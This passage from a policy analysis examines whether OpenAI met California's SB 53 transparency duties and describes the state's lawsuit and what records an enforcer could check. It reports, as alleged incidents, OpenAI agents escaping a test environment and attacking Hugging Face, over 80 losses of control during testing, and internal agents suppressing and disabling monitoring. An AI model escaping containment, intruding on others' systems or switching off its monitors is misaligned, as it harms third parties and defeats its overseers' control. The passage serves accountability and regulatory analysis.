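Confidentiality is a poor explanation for the omission, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from a tier number. If OpenAI had removed a required conclusion to protect a secret, it would normally have had to mark the redaction. An oversight could explain the omission in the June preview, but is less likely after three releases.

A more plausible reason is that the tests are immature. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework for relying on measurements of loss of control that do not yet exist, because the field has no agreed way to evaluate it. OpenAI describes its own loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except for risks related to self-improvement, so it could say that assigning a tier wasn't "practicable". But it could have said so in a sentence, as it did in February when it acknowledged that it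 had no robust test for long-range autonomy. SB 53's duty to summarise an assessment also applies when the assessment is uncertain.

OpenAI might instead have left the tier out because it looked bad. In July its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so a high loss-of-control rating for its next model would have attracted attention. The timing counts somewhat against this explanation, because OpenAI had already left the tiers out of the GPT-5.6 preview card in June, before the attack. It did the same in the next two cards. A general decision to report only under the Preparedness Framework would explain all three omissions.

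If OpenAI made such a decision, it would have left the tiers out regardless of what its assessments found, how thorough they were, or whether it did them at all. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1, and the three omissions would count as roughly one piece of evidence. A court might still treat each release as a separate violation. The number of violations is arguable, though, because one transparency report could have covered both the preview and the July version of GPT-5.6 if the July version wasn't substantially modified.

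### What followed, and California's lawsuit

OpenAI had promised in February to clarify the Preparedness Framework. By August, it was rewriting the whole document, after Astra approached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). That month, OpenAI also called for California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The proposal addresses the Hugging Face attack, but it wouldn't settle what a system card must contain.

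California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation of the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI over different conduct. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a provision on public nuisance, but not SB 53.

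The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and tested them in a flawed environment, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. The complaint's introduction is about experimental models that OpenAI was training and testing in July. SB 53 requires transparency reports only for deployed models, so a missing report would not have been an obvious basis for a case about unreleased models.

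SB 53 could still enter the case through the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can show that a practice was unlawful by showing that it breached another statute. However, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the unfair competition claim as one about misleading safety statements and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It mentions neither SB 53 nor risk tiers. News stories leave out much of a complaint, so the omission is only moderate evidence that the state didn't rely on either.

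The central accusation of deception concerns statements OpenAI allegedly made. According to the complaint, the company assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, even though it had ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping.

California uses gaps in what OpenAI has disclosed to explain why the known incidents "may just be the tip of the iceberg", not as proof that the Hugging Face attack broke the law. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the state's claim that the extent of the violations is "unknown due to OpenAI's lack of transparency and misrepresentations". Bonta's office also said that OpenAI had not answered "detailed questions" about other attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

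Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI, in September according to the Los Angeles Times and in October according to IBTimes UK. Neither outlet says whether the unanswered questions were part of the subpoena, or whether OpenAI had objected to them or missed a deadline. OpenAI had answered some questions. According to IBTimes UK, it told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to share information.

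The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, court orders changing OpenAI's conduct, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Bonta's choice of the older laws is weak evidence that he had rejected the Midas Project's complaints. He could have chosen them simply because they suit the Hugging Face facts, and his office doesn't reveal whether it is investigating anything else. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK reported on them.

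The later incidents don't settle the February dispute either. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, which safeguards against misalignment are meant to prevent. This makes the Midas Project's concern look well founded, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same abilities or that the framework required the safeguards in February.

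### What an enforcer would need to see

The Carnegie Endowment's report takes a "trust but verify" view of SB 53, under which an enforcer should test OpenAI's claim that it is "confident" of compliance. Ziosi and her colleagues also list the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices California still has to make. OpenAI's two frameworks show why this choice is difficult. A precise promise gives an enforcer something to check, but the company can break the law by failing to keep it. A company can lower that risk by writing "where appropriate and practicable", as OpenAI did. If California punishes companies for breaking precise promises but accepts vague ones, it will encourage companies to write vague promises.

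An enforcer could settle much of the factual dispute with records OpenAI has said it keeps. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to document the reports the Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning. For GPT-5.3-Codex, those records should show whether the group considered long-range autonomy before the release, what evidence it had, and whether anyone at the company at the time read the safeguards requirement the way the Midas Project did.

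The key documents for Astra are the Model Report and the written justification, described in OpenAI's May framework, for accepting the model's risks. Europe's AI Office should already have the report if OpenAI has followed the Code of Practice. If the report contains a loss-of-control assessment, the question for California is whether the public card summarised it adequately. If it doesn't, OpenAI would have to explain why it told the public that it makes such assessments.
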